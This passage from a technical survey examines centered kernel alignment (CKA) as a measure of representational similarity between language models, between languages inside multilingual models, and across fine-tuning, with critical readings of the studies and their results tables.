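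This is only a possible explanation. On a mixture of texts that includes code, Radwan found that the largest component separates code from ordinary prose almost perfectly, so this component can also reflect content. Leaving the first token out of the average, or using sentences of equal length, would show how much of the 0.907 comes from length.

Radwan also compared the trained models with untrained ones of the same architectures, found a median score of 0.041, and concluded that the similarity comes from training, not architecture. But this comparison doesn't measure how similar untrained models are to each other. *Convergence Without Understanding*, a May 2026 preprint, measured this for 14 models and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. The two results are compatible, because untrained networks can resemble one another while differing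 from trained networks. Together they suggest that a high score between trained models doesn't by itself show that training made them alike.

### Comparisons that find little similarity

The lowest scores come from *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which compared RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model, with Tulu-Pythia-6.9B, a Transformer. One might expect these models to match well, because both have 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, use the same tokenizer and were first trained on the same text collection. The shared tokenizer also made it possible to compare them token by token.

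Between RWKV and Pythia, layers at the same position had an average CKA of 0.05, and all other pairs averaged 0.03. Only 2 of RWKV's 32 layers best matched the Pythia layer at the same position, while 26 best matched Pythia's first or last layer.

Yet Pythia and RWKV share a good deal of information. On held-out text, linear maps at five depths predicted about half the variance of one model's activations from the other's. When a trained adapter joined the first 5 layers of Pythia to the last 27 layers of RWKV, the combined model answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone. Scaling may explain the contrast between these results and the CKA scores. The linear maps used activations scaled to give every neuron the same variance, while the CKA scores used raw activations. A few tokens or neurons with huge values in one model could bring CKA close to zero without changing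 the rest of the activations.

*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, also found clear differences between models. It compared last-layer representations of the last token in eleven models of about 7 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from HumanEval and Winogrande, which tests common sense by asking which of two options fills a gap in a sentence.

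Klabunde and colleagues applied four measures, one of which counts the nearest neighbours each input shares between two models. The average correlation between the measures' scores was 0.65 on HumanEval but only 0.35 on Winogrande. On Winogrande, for example, Falcon looked unlike the other models under nearest-neighbour overlap and one other measure, but not under the remaining two. A second set of comparisons, which included CKA, also showed discrepancies between measures. They concluded that representations don't seem to be universal across language models. They caution that they had fewer prompts than neurons, which may inflate the scores of measures that fit an alignment between models.

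The choice of prompts affected the results as much as the choice of similarity measure. The average correlation between the Winogrande and HumanEval scores was 0.34, so models that were alike on one set often differed on the other. The choice of token may partly explain this. Every Winogrande prompt ends just before the model has to answer "1" or "2", so the last token's representation in the last layer mostly has to encode that choice. A HumanEval prompt ends just before the model has to start writing a program. However, Potter and colleagues also found relatively low agreement between scores from GSM8K and WikiText, even though they used the last token for both.

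The main CKA comparisons differ in nearly every choice:

| Study | Inputs | Activations | Layers | CKA between models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | Four sets of 817–1,319 prompts | Last token | Average over all pairs of layers | From 0.106 on WikiText | ICML 2026 |
| Radwan | 5,000 film-review sentences | Average over tokens | Middle layer | 0.834–0.978 (calibrated) | Preprint |
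| *Convergence Without Understanding* | 800 reasoning problems | Last token | Several depths | 0.830 on easy problems, 0.897 on hard ones | Preprint |
| Kotama and colleagues | Tens of thousands of tokens from instruction texts | Each token separately | All pairs of layers | 0.05 at the same position | Preprint |

Any two rows of the table differ in more than one respect, so the table can't show how much each choice contributes. A cleaner experiment would keep the models and texts fixed and compare results from the last token, the average over tokens and the individual tokens.

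### Broad agreement and local disagreement

Two models' representations can match in which texts are very different but not in which are most alike. In their October 2026 preprint *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla tested this with 16 models, including BERT-type models, versions of GPT-2 and recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each sentence, they averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over the tokens.

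Wu and Khosla used representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead of CKA. RSA computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, then correlates the two models' rankings of those distances. Because it uses ranks, a few very large distances influence it less than they influence CKA. On web text, RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. It fell to about 0.10 when restricted to each sentence's nearest 0.5% of the collection, and was 0.31 with the nearest 20%.

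A correlation tends to fall when the distances cover a narrower range, so some of this drop would be expected. But the method doesn't always produce a drop. Wu and Khosla constructed an artificial example in which local agreement was perfect and overall agreement was only 0.14.

They also changed the sentences given to one model but not the other. Paraphrasing lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling the word order lowered it to 0.22. Adding or removing a negation lowered it by a similar amount, from 0.43 to 0.18. Exchanging who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed the score. The overall score can therefore be high even when the two models receive sentences with different meanings. Even when both models received lists of invented words, RSA was 0.31, so some of the agreement doesn't depend on meaning.

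### Blocks of similar layers within a model

Heatmaps of single language models often contain large bright squares, like those of very wide and deep image networks. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, marked as a NeurIPS 2026 paper, Usama and Jung (2026) computed linear CKA between all layers of each of thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged activations over each of 512 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long. The heatmaps show a group of early layers, a large middle block and a group of late layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the early and late layers also resembled each other more than they resembled the middle layers.

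Usama and Jung emphasise that pairs of non-adjacent layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 outnumber such pairs of adjacent layers by 3.6 to 15.9 times. But a 36-layer model has 35 adjacent pairs and 595 non-adjacent ones, so a high ratio is to be expected. Dividing their counts by the number of possible pairs gives a different picture:

| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs with CKA of at least 0.8 | Non-adjacent pairs with CKA of at least 0.8 |
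|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 36 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 100% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 97% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 98% | 19% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 91% | 19% |

Adjacent layers are nearly always similar, but the share of distant layers that are similar varies widely between models. In Gemma 2 2B, even the first and last layers have a CKA score of at least 0.8 with each other. The 26 layers of a working language model are unlikely to all do the same thing, so a few large directions may determine most of the score, as dominant datapoints do in image networks.

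Tokens with huge activations could supply those directions. The length effect can't occur here because all passages have the same number of tokens, and centering removes anything that a first token adds equally to every passage. But some models also have huge activations at certain punctuation marks, which only some passages contain. Skip connections would carry these activations through many layers. If the activations appeared early in a model and disappeared near the end, the early and late layers would resemble each other more than they resembled the middle layers, as in Qwen2.5 7B.

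Redundant layers may also have a cause that doesn't involve unusual tokens. Usama and Jung cite work that attributes them to the way these models normalise their activations. The activations grow with depth, so each later layer changes its input relatively little. The heatmaps fit both explanations. Recomputing them without the tokens that have the largest activations, as Nguyen and colleagues did with images, would help to distinguish between the two.

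Layers can be highly similar without being interchangeable. Usama and Jung's compression method sorts layers into groups of similar ones, keeps one layer from each group and briefly retrains the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the layer that changed its input most gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its group gave 450 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). The method grouped this model's layers by cosine similarity rather than CKA, but most of them are also highly similar under CKA.

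### Similar representations and different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* examines whether models that represent a problem similarly also answer it the same way. It compares 14 instruction-following models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text).

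The models were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. The CKA between two models with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters differed by nearly the same amount between hard and easy problems. Both groups have far fewer problems than the models have neurons, which probably inflates all the scores, but the groups are similar enough in size that this is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

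The pattern depends on the subject. Hard problems scored 0.110 higher than easy ones in science and 0.084 higher on common misconceptions, but only 0.007 higher in HellaSwag. In mathematics the order reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. The preprint suggests, but does not test, that models that succeed at arithmetic must work alike because there are few correct ways to do it. It also reports that attention is spread more evenly across the words of harder problems, which could make the models' representations more alike, though this evidence is only correlational.

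The preprint also reports CKA separately for problems on which the two models in a pair gave the same answer and problems on which they gave different answers. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.906 when the answers were the same and 0.951 when they were different. It was highest, at 0.959, when both models were wrong. Two models can therefore arrange a set of problems almost identically and still answer them differently.

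This result is weaker evidence that disagreement is associated with greater similarity, because the sizes of the two sets of problems vary between pairs of models, and ordinary CKA rises when there are fewer inputs. The sets may also contain different mixtures of subjects, since two wrong models are more likely to give different answers to a mathematics problem, where the answer can be any number, than to a question with a few options. A set that mixes mathematics with other subjects can have a high CKA score just because both models separate the subjects.

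Two models can have high CKA and still give different answers, partly because CKA gives little weight to directions with low variance. The subject and wording of a problem probably account for much more of the variance between prompts than the choice between two answers does, so a different answer can have almost no effect on the score.

The split by processing stage is even larger. For each model, the preprint found the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 for the layers before this point and 0.274 for those after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. Both averages concern the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any text. The result is therefore about early and late layers, although the preprint calls it a gap between processing the input and generating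 the output.

The 0.274 average is also hard to reconcile with the average CKA of 0.917 that the same preprint reports for deep layers. The two averages may cover different layers or pair them differently, but until that is clear, 0.274 is an uncertain estimate of how much late layers differ. The preprint also reports a score of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where each token has a fixed vector, and attributes it to the models' different vocabularies. The score may instead be 0.000 simply because all prompts end with the same token, which would have the same vector every time and leave no variation to compare.

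The preprint then tested whether models use the information about correctness they share. A classifier trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier used changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. These directions evidently have little influence on the answers, but the models may still use other parts of their similar representations.

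Similarity does correlate with some kinds of behaviour. Potter and colleagues had their models play cooperative games in pairs. In one, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner tried to guess the word. Correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pair. Pairs with higher CKA also tended to produce less original stories and poems. Similarity in early layers predicted these outcomes best, which the researchers suggest may reflect a similar understanding of words. But the most similar pair is a model playing with itself, so it would be useful to know how strong the relationship is among pairs of different models.

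In ordinary classification, how strongly similar representations go with similar predictions varies with the task. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, tests this relationship across models. For the small language model SmolLM2, CKA computed on the last token of the prompt had a correlation of 0.50 with agreement in predictions on film-review sentiment, but only 0.12 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

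## The same sentence in different languages inside one model

CKA can also compare two languages within one network. Researchers run sentences and their translations through one multilingual model, rather than the same inputs through two models, and compare the two sets of representations at each layer. A high score means that when the model represents two English sentences as similar, it usually represents their French translations as similar too.

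Much of the interest in this comparison comes from zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. A multilingual model fine-tuned on a task in English can often do the same task in Russian or Arabic without training examples in those languages. One explanation is that the model represents a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way, so what it learns from the English examples also works for other languages.

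### What a score between languages leaves out

The matrix X has one row per English sentence, and Y has one row per translation, in the same order. A sentence and its translation usually have different numbers of tokens, so most studies average the activations over each sentence's tokens. X and Y come from the same layer, so each column corresponds to the same neuron in both matrices, but CKA doesn't use this correspondence.

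CKA therefore can't detect a constant vector that the model adds to the representation of every French sentence, or a rotation of all the French representations relative to the English ones.

Rotation can greatly affect transfer between languages. Suppose a layer represents four English sentences as the four-input square from the worked example, and their French translations as the same square turned by 90 degrees. CKA is 1, but a classifier that learned from English to use only the sign of the first neuron would classify just two of the four French sentences correctly. A high score shows that the two languages have the same arrangement, but transfer also requires the same orientation.

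### Separately trained and jointly trained models

In the first of these studies to use CKA, *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Wu, Conneau and colleagues trained eight-layer models to predict masked words in Wikipedia text. Some models learned a single language, and others learned English together with French, Russian or another language. They then computed linear CKA on translated sentences from XNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another.

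The bilingual models had only slightly higher similarity between languages than pairs of separately trained models. Using an untrained network for the non-English sentences gave the lowest scores, which serve as a lower bound. In both the bilingual and the separate models, similarity was highest in the first few layers and lowest in the last few. In *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Wu (2022) tentatively attributes the low similarity in the last layers to the training task, because filling in a masked word requires identifying which language the word should be in.

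The bilingual models had a smaller advantage for more distant language pairs. Sharing a model made the representations of English and French more similar, but had little effect on those of English and Chinese.

CKA ignores rotation, which partly explains the small difference between joint and separate training. Separately trained models have no common orientation, so Wu, Conneau and colleagues had to fit a rotation, using about 10,000 translated sentences, before they could match sentences across models. They then looked for each sentence's translation among its nearest neighbours. Both the paper and the thesis report that the accuracy of this search had a correlation above 0.9 with CKA for each of the four language pairs.

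That correlation is to be expected, because the search allows any rotation and CKA ignores rotations. It doesn't show that CKA can predict transfer inside a single model, where nobody fits a rotation. Even with a fitted rotation, the best layer depended on the task. Sentence search worked best in the lower layers, where CKA was highest, but parsing and named-entity recognition transferred best from the middle layers.

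Experiments that don't use CKA show more clearly what joint training adds. The researchers fine-tuned bilingual models on English XNLI examples and tested them on French, Russian and Chinese, where accuracy averaged 70.2%. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Giving each language its own first three layers lowered it by 3.4 points, and giving each its own first six lowered it by 22.6. So transfer depends mainly on sharing enough layers, which probably forces the two languages into a common orientation.

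Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, 2026) repeated the comparison of separate models, this time using generative models, which predict the next word. They compared all 36 pairs of nine languages using the Goldfish models, which share an architecture but are each trained on a single language. As a control, they shuffled the sentences in one language so that none was paired with its translation.

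| Representation compared (last layer, FLORES sentences) | Translations | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a sentence's tokens | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Average that gives later tokens more weight | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Individual words matched with their translations | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Related languages scored higher. With later tokens given more weight, English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Difference in syntax was the best single predictor of the score, and models trained on more text were more similar. Similarity hardly changed with depth, unlike in the 2019 models.

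Part of the gap between translations and shuffled sentences could come from sentence length, as in Radwan's comparison. Zhou and colleagues argue that surface statistics can't explain the gap, because both conditions use the same sentences. But long sentences usually have long translations, and shuffling breaks this link as well as the link in meaning. The matched words are less open to this objection, and their similarity, though lower, is still far above the shuffled control. The control scores also differ between languages. In the middle layer, English scored 0.84 with Tagalog and 0.81 with Amharic, but 0.25 and 0.41 after shuffling.

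A test of the models' output is more convincing. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation between an English and a German model, ran the English model on questions about countries' capitals, and inserted its rotated activations into the German model. In most cases the German model gave the English model's answer. The two models' activations must therefore share some factual content in a form the German model can use.

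### First align, then predict

A model trained on many languages can have a different profile across its layers. Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, studied multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They fine-tuned it in one language on three tasks: parsing a sentence's grammar, labelling parts of speech and recognising names. They then measured linear CKA between languages at each layer on a separate set of translated sentences.

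CKA between English and Russian rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then fell, regardless of the fine-tuning task. The trend was the same for other languages and for mBERT before fine-tuning, so it comes from the original training. Muller and colleagues concluded that the lower layers align the representations of different languages and the upper layers carry out the task.

They tested this conclusion without CKA by resetting layers. They replaced the weights of two neighbouring layers with random values, fine-tuned the whole model as usual, and measured how much performance changed. If the original weights of those layers matter mainly for transfer, resetting them should hurt other languages much more than the language used for fine-tuning. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, after fine-tuning on English.

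| Layers reset | Parsing, English | Parsing, other languages | Names, English | Names, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 | −2.66 | −8.28 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 | −2.14 | −5.09 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 | −1.43 | −3.07 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 | −0.23 | −0.47 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The lowest layers mattered most for performance in other languages, while performance in English recovered almost completely after every reset. Fine-tuning in Russian or Arabic gave much the same results.

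Muller and colleagues tested whether resetting layers hurts parsing more in other languages simply because those languages are unlike the training examples. They ran the English parser on other kinds of English text. Resetting the two lowest layers lowered its score by 0.91 points on literature and 2.14 on web text, but by 5.82 on French translations of the original English test sentences. The lower layers therefore have a specific role in transfer between languages.

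The resets show which layers transfer needs, but they don't show that the languages converge in those layers. Fine-tuning on English can teach a reset layer to process English again, but it provides no examples of Russian words, so performance in Russian would fall even if the lost weights had only handled Russian vocabulary. The CKA results give some evidence of convergence, since similarity between languages also dropped when the researchers reset the lower layers. The upper layers are also less clearly "language-agnostic" than Muller and colleagues suggest. Resetting them did little harm in any language, so fine-tuning can relearn whatever the tasks need from them.

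Languages with higher CKA to the fine-tuning language also tended to lose less performance in transfer. The strength of the rank correlation was 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.47 for named-entity recognition. Languages that are closely related to the fine-tuning language, or that have a lot of training text, could have both higher similarity and better transfer, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

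The peak at layer 5 differs from the 2019 result, in which the first few layers were the most similar. The older models had fewer layers and learned at most two languages, and the two studies used different sentences. Both studies found that similarity declines towards the output.

### A model that transfers despite a CKA near zero

A 2019 study of mBERT by Singh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that languages diverge with depth. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, attribute the conflict to method. Singh and colleagues used PWCCA and represented each sentence by a special token at its start instead of an average over its tokens. Replacing PWCCA with SVCCA or CKA was enough to make their results agree with the others.

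Del and Fishel then showed that CKA can go wrong too. They trained three versions of XLM-R, a multilingual model that predicts masked words, on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differ only in where they normalise their activations (rescale them to a standard range). One version, Normformer, has extra normalisation steps inside each layer.

After fine-tuning on English XNLI, all three versions transferred about equally well, with 72% accuracy in French and 70% to 72% in Bulgarian. In two of them, CKA between languages was fairly high at every layer. In the third, Normformer, it rose over the first layers, then dropped to almost zero at layer 6 and stayed there through the last layer. A second Normformer trained from a different seed gave the same result.

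The upper layers of Normformer still represented translations similarly. Del and Fishel took 10,000 English sentences and found the nearest French sentence to each, without fitting any rotation. In layers 6 to 12, the nearest sentence was the correct translation more than half the time, while guessing would be right once in 10,000 tries. SVCCA and PWCCA gave scores of about 0.5 to 0.8 for the same layers.

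The cause is uncertain. Del and Fishel suspect CKA's denominator, the way it weights directions by their variance, or both. A single neuron with very large activations could produce such a result. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated neurons, 767 of which have the same values for each sentence and its translation. If the last neuron has 1,000 times the variance of any other and its values in the two languages are unrelated, CKA is below 0.001. Dominant datapoints lower the score between seeds in a similar way. Recomputing CKA without the largest components would show whether this happened in Normformer.

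### Average Neuron-Wise Correlation

As an alternative, Del and Fishel proposed Average Neuron-Wise Correlation (ANC). It relies on the fact that CKA ignores, namely that both languages use the same neurons. For each neuron i, one takes the correlation between its activations xᵢ on the English sentences and its activations yᵢ on the translations, drops the sign, and averages over all n neurons:

ANC = (1/n) Σᵢ |corr(xᵢ, yᵢ)|

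The 2020 comparison of ten language models measured neuron similarity by searching another model for each neuron's best match. ANC needs no such search, but it works only within a single network.

ANC is better suited than CKA to studying transfer in one respect. A classifier trained on English assigns a weight to each neuron, and those weights can work for French only if the neurons behave similarly in French. The two measures can disagree, as in the example of the rotated square, where ANC is 0 and CKA is 1, and the example with one very large neuron, where ANC is above 0.99 and CKA is close to 0.

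Dropping the correlation's sign is harder to justify, because the next layer applies the same weights to both languages. Del and Fishel argue that a negative weight in that layer can reverse a negative correlation, but it can't reverse a neuron for French alone. ANC also counts every neuron equally, however little it varies, and, like CKA, ignores constant differences between languages.

Similarity also rises and then falls when measured with ANC in mBERT and in the standard XLM-R, where the average correlation reaches about 0.7, and in all three of Del and Fishel's own models, including Normformer. Del and Fishel then tested larger models on English paired with French, German, Russian and Estonian. They found the same pattern in four sizes of XLM-R, from 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and in five sizes of XGLM, a family of generative models with 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters.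 The pattern is therefore not specific to small models or to those that predict masked words. All the languages in these tests are European, though, and Del and Fishel recommend using ANC alongside the older measures for other languages.

### Current generative models

Many of the newest open models are hybrids that combine two kinds of layer. Full-attention layers can use every earlier token directly, while recurrent layers compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, which uses fewer computing resources for long texts. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four hybrids with similar models that have no recurrent layers, using English text and translations into 13 other languages.

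They used a variant called SoftCKA, which compares tokens without first averaging them. For each sentence and its translation, it fills a table with the similarity of every English token to every token of the translation, using the RBF kernel. It then centers the table's rows and columns, and adds up the squared entries to give h₁₂. Doing the same within each language gives h₁₁ and h₂₂, and the score sums all three over the sentence pairs:

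SoftCKA = Σ h₁₂ / √(Σ h₁₁ · Σ h₂₂)

The table compares English activations directly with those of the other language. Rotating only one language's activations would change SoftCKA but not ordinary CKA, so the two scores can disagree when the languages' activations are oriented differently.

In the models without recurrent layers, SoftCKA rose smoothly towards the middle and fell in the final layers, as in mBERT. In the hybrids, it changed abruptly around each full-attention layer, most sharply at the first. Languages were also less similar in most of the hybrids. In the hybrid version of Granite 4.0, which has full attention in only 4 of its 40 layers, similarity was lower for all 13 languages. In Qwen3.5, it was lower than in Qwen3 for 10 of the 13. The results for the OLMo pair were mixed.

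The pairs of models are not perfectly matched. The two OLMo models share training data, but their developers deliberately left multilingual text out of it. The abrupt changes are stronger evidence than the lower scores because they occur within each hybrid at predictable layers. The changes were also absent from models that combine full attention with layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, so mixing two kinds of layer is not enough to produce them.

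Bandarkar and colleagues then trained hybrids with different layer orders to imitate a full-attention model on multilingual text. Hybrids with alternative orders all learned faster than those with the usual order, by up to 2.5 times, though this does not necessarily come from greater similarity between languages.

Similarity between two languages' representations also goes with better transfer when a model learns from examples in the prompt. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studies prompts with examples in one language and the task in another. CKA between the two languages correlated with performance much more strongly than measures of linguistic similarity did, although the strength of the correlation varied with the task and model. The paper computes CKA only in the last layer, so it can't show whether CKA in the middle layers would predict transfer better.

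### Using CKA to choose which layer to edit

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu used layerwise CKA in trying to remove knowledge from a model in every language while training on only three. They planned to edit a layer in which the languages share a representation, so that the change would carry over to the languages not used in training.

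For each layer, they computed linear CKA between the last-token representations of chemistry questions translated into different languages, then averaged it over all language pairs. A second score measured how strongly the representations group by language regardless of content. Layers qualified if their CKA was above the model's average and their second score was low.

| Model | Number of layers | Qualifying layers |
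|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8–23 |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | 5–22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 19–24 |

The qualifying layers cover most of the middle of the network in Llama and BLOOM, but lie well past the middle in Qwen2.5. Their boundaries also depend on a threshold for the second score, which the researchers set separately for each model after looking at its curves. A slightly stricter threshold would end the Llama range at layer 17.

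To test the choice of layer, they fine-tuned the models on school subjects, then tried to erase chemistry while keeping history and law. They trained on English, Spanish and Portuguese, and also tested Llama on German, French, Hindi and Italian. The table shows Llama's average accuracy over all seven languages after they edited a single layer with RMU, which pushes the activations for unwanted content towards a random direction.

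| Layer edited | Chemistry (lower is better) | History and law (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 44.6% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% |

Editing layer 2 erased the model's knowledge of chemistry, but also most of its knowledge of history and law in the languages left out of training. In German, accuracy on those subjects fell from 58% to 1%. Editing layer 30 erased almost nothing, even in English. Editing worked well at both layer 9 and layer 16. This is consistent with a shared representation in the middle layers, and the evidence doesn't rely on CKA to measure success.

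The results are weaker evidence that CKA can pick the best layer. For this method, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu chose the first qualifying layer where CKA peaked. In Llama that was layer 9, but layer 16 did better on both measures. In Qwen2.5 they chose layer 19 and used layer 23 as an example of editing too deep. Both layers met their criteria, but chemistry accuracy was 15.8% after editing layer 19 and 33.7% after editing layer 23.

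The effect of editing an early layer also depends on the erasure method. With SimNPO, which trains the model directly against the unwanted answers, editing one of Llama's earliest layers left 0.7% accuracy in chemistry and 55.3% in history and law, compared with 0.0% and 58.6% after editing layer 9. An early edit therefore doesn't always damage the other languages, and the large difference between layers 2 and 9 under RMU is partly due to RMU.

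## Which layers fine-tuning changes

To see what fine-tuning changes, researchers record a network's activations on a set of inputs, train it further, and run the same inputs through it again. Each layer is compared with its earlier version, since layer 5 of the fine-tuned network started out as layer 5 of the original. Any CKA score below 1 must come from the extra training, whereas two separately trained models can differ for many reasons.

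Scores usually stay near 1 in the early layers and fall towards the output. CKA compares representations, and a layer's representation depends on the weights of every earlier layer as well as its own. The scores therefore don't by themselves establish the common conclusion that fine-tuning leaves early layers unchanged and changes late ones.

### How a change can grow from layer to layer

Suppose a network has six layers of two neurons each. Before fine-tuning, the first neuron in every layer carries a signal and the second is always zero. Fine-tuning changes only the weights of layer 1. Its second neuron now carries a new signal that is uncorrelated with the first neuron's signal and has 1% of its variance. Each later layer copies the first neuron and doubles the second, as it did before fine-tuning.

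CKA between a layer before and after fine-tuning is 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the variance of the second neuron divided by that of the first. Doubling the second neuron's activations while leaving the first neuron's unchanged quadruples r.

| Layer | New weights? | r after fine-tuning | CKA with the same layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | No | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 3 | No | 0.16 | 0.99 |
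| 4 | No | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 5 | No | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| 6 | No | 10.24 | 0.10 |

Only layer 1 has new weights, but it has the highest CKA score. Its new signal is too small to affect CKA noticeably, even though it ends up dominating the output. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that fine-tuning had left layer 1 unchanged and heavily changed layers 5 and 6.

Real networks can amplify changes like this or filter them out. If they filter them out, the scores rise again with depth. In both cases, the scores alone don't show where the weights changed.

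Two kinds of experiment help show which layers' weight changes affect what the network can do. In a freezing experiment, researchers hold some layers' weights fixed during fine-tuning and check whether the network still learns the new task. In a resetting experiment, they restore some layers' old weights after fine-tuning and check which abilities return. In the example, resetting layer 1 would restore the whole network, and resetting layers 2 to 6 would have no effect.

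### From photographs to chest X-rays

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained 50-layer ResNets to recognise diseases in chest X-rays. Some networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and others from random weights. The table gives the CKA scores for the first convolution and the four stages that follow it.

| Networks compared | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
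|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network and its pretrained starting point | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned networks | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned network and one trained from random weights | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two networks trained from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned networks' similarity to the pretrained network falls steadily with depth. In every column, two fine-tuned networks are more similar to each other than one of them is to the pretrained network. In stage 1, for example, the two fine-tuned networks score 0.82 with each other, and the score with the pretrained network is 0.46. Training on X-rays must therefore move both networks partly in the same direction.

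The scores are strangely low. Two networks trained from random weights score 0.002 in the first layer, although both receive the same images and Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers agree well across seeds. The X-rays, the architecture or some detail of the calculation could be responsible, so the scores are safer to compare with one another than with those of other studies. Neyshabur and colleagues also describe networks trained from random weights as an order of magnitude less similar than fine-tuned ones, even near the output, but the gap in stage 4 is only about fourfold.

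In other measurements, which don't use CKA, they moved in a straight line from the weights of one fine-tuned network to those of another, and all the networks along the way performed well. Between two networks trained from random weights, performance collapsed partway, even if both had started from the same random weights. Two networks therefore stay close together if they share a pretrained starting point, but not necessarily if they share a random one.

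The distance between the weights of two networks also increased towards the output. Changes accumulating from earlier layers can't explain this, because a layer's weights, unlike its activations, don't depend on its input at the time of measurement. However, the later stages of a ResNet-50 have far more weights than the early ones, which increases the distance even if each weight moves equally far. The higher layers were also more sensitive to disturbances of their weights. The researchers concluded that lower layers hold general features and higher layers more specialised ones.

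Pretraining also helps for reasons other than the early features that fine-tuning preserves. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the training images of other tasks into blocks, down to single pixels, and shuffled them, which destroys edges and shapes. Networks that started from pretrained weights still learned these scrambled images faster than networks that started from random weights. Visual features can't explain this advantage, which the researchers attribute to low-level statistics such as the distribution of pixel values.

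### Resetting layers after a second task

When a network learns a second task, it often becomes much worse at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* uses CKA to locate the layers responsible, then tests the result by freezing and resetting them.

In the main experiment, a network learns two tasks in sequence, first classifying five CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and then the other five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Each task has its own output layer, or head, on top of a shared body. The researchers used three convolutional architectures: VGG, which has no skip connections, and ResNet and DenseNet, which have them. In all three, CKA between the network before and after training on the second task was high in the lower stages and much lower in the higher ones.

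The researchers then froze the lowest stages before training on the second task. The networks learned it about as well as they had without freezing, so they did not need to change those stages. This doesn't prove that the stages stay the same when they are free to change, but resetting stages after training comes closer to testing that. When the researchers restored the highest stages to their weights from before the second task and kept the new weights in the lower stages, accuracy on the first task rose significantly. Resetting the lowest stages instead helped much less.

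The late layers from before fine-tuning worked well on the output of the fine-tuned early layers. This is strong evidence against the idea that late layers changed only because early ones did, since the old late layers would then have received unfamiliar input and performed badly. Most of the damage therefore came from the late layers' own weights.

The researchers also measured how much information about the first task the network had lost. After the network had learned the second task, they trained a linear classifier on activations from throughout the network to sort the first task's images.

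| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| New linear classifier on the activations after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
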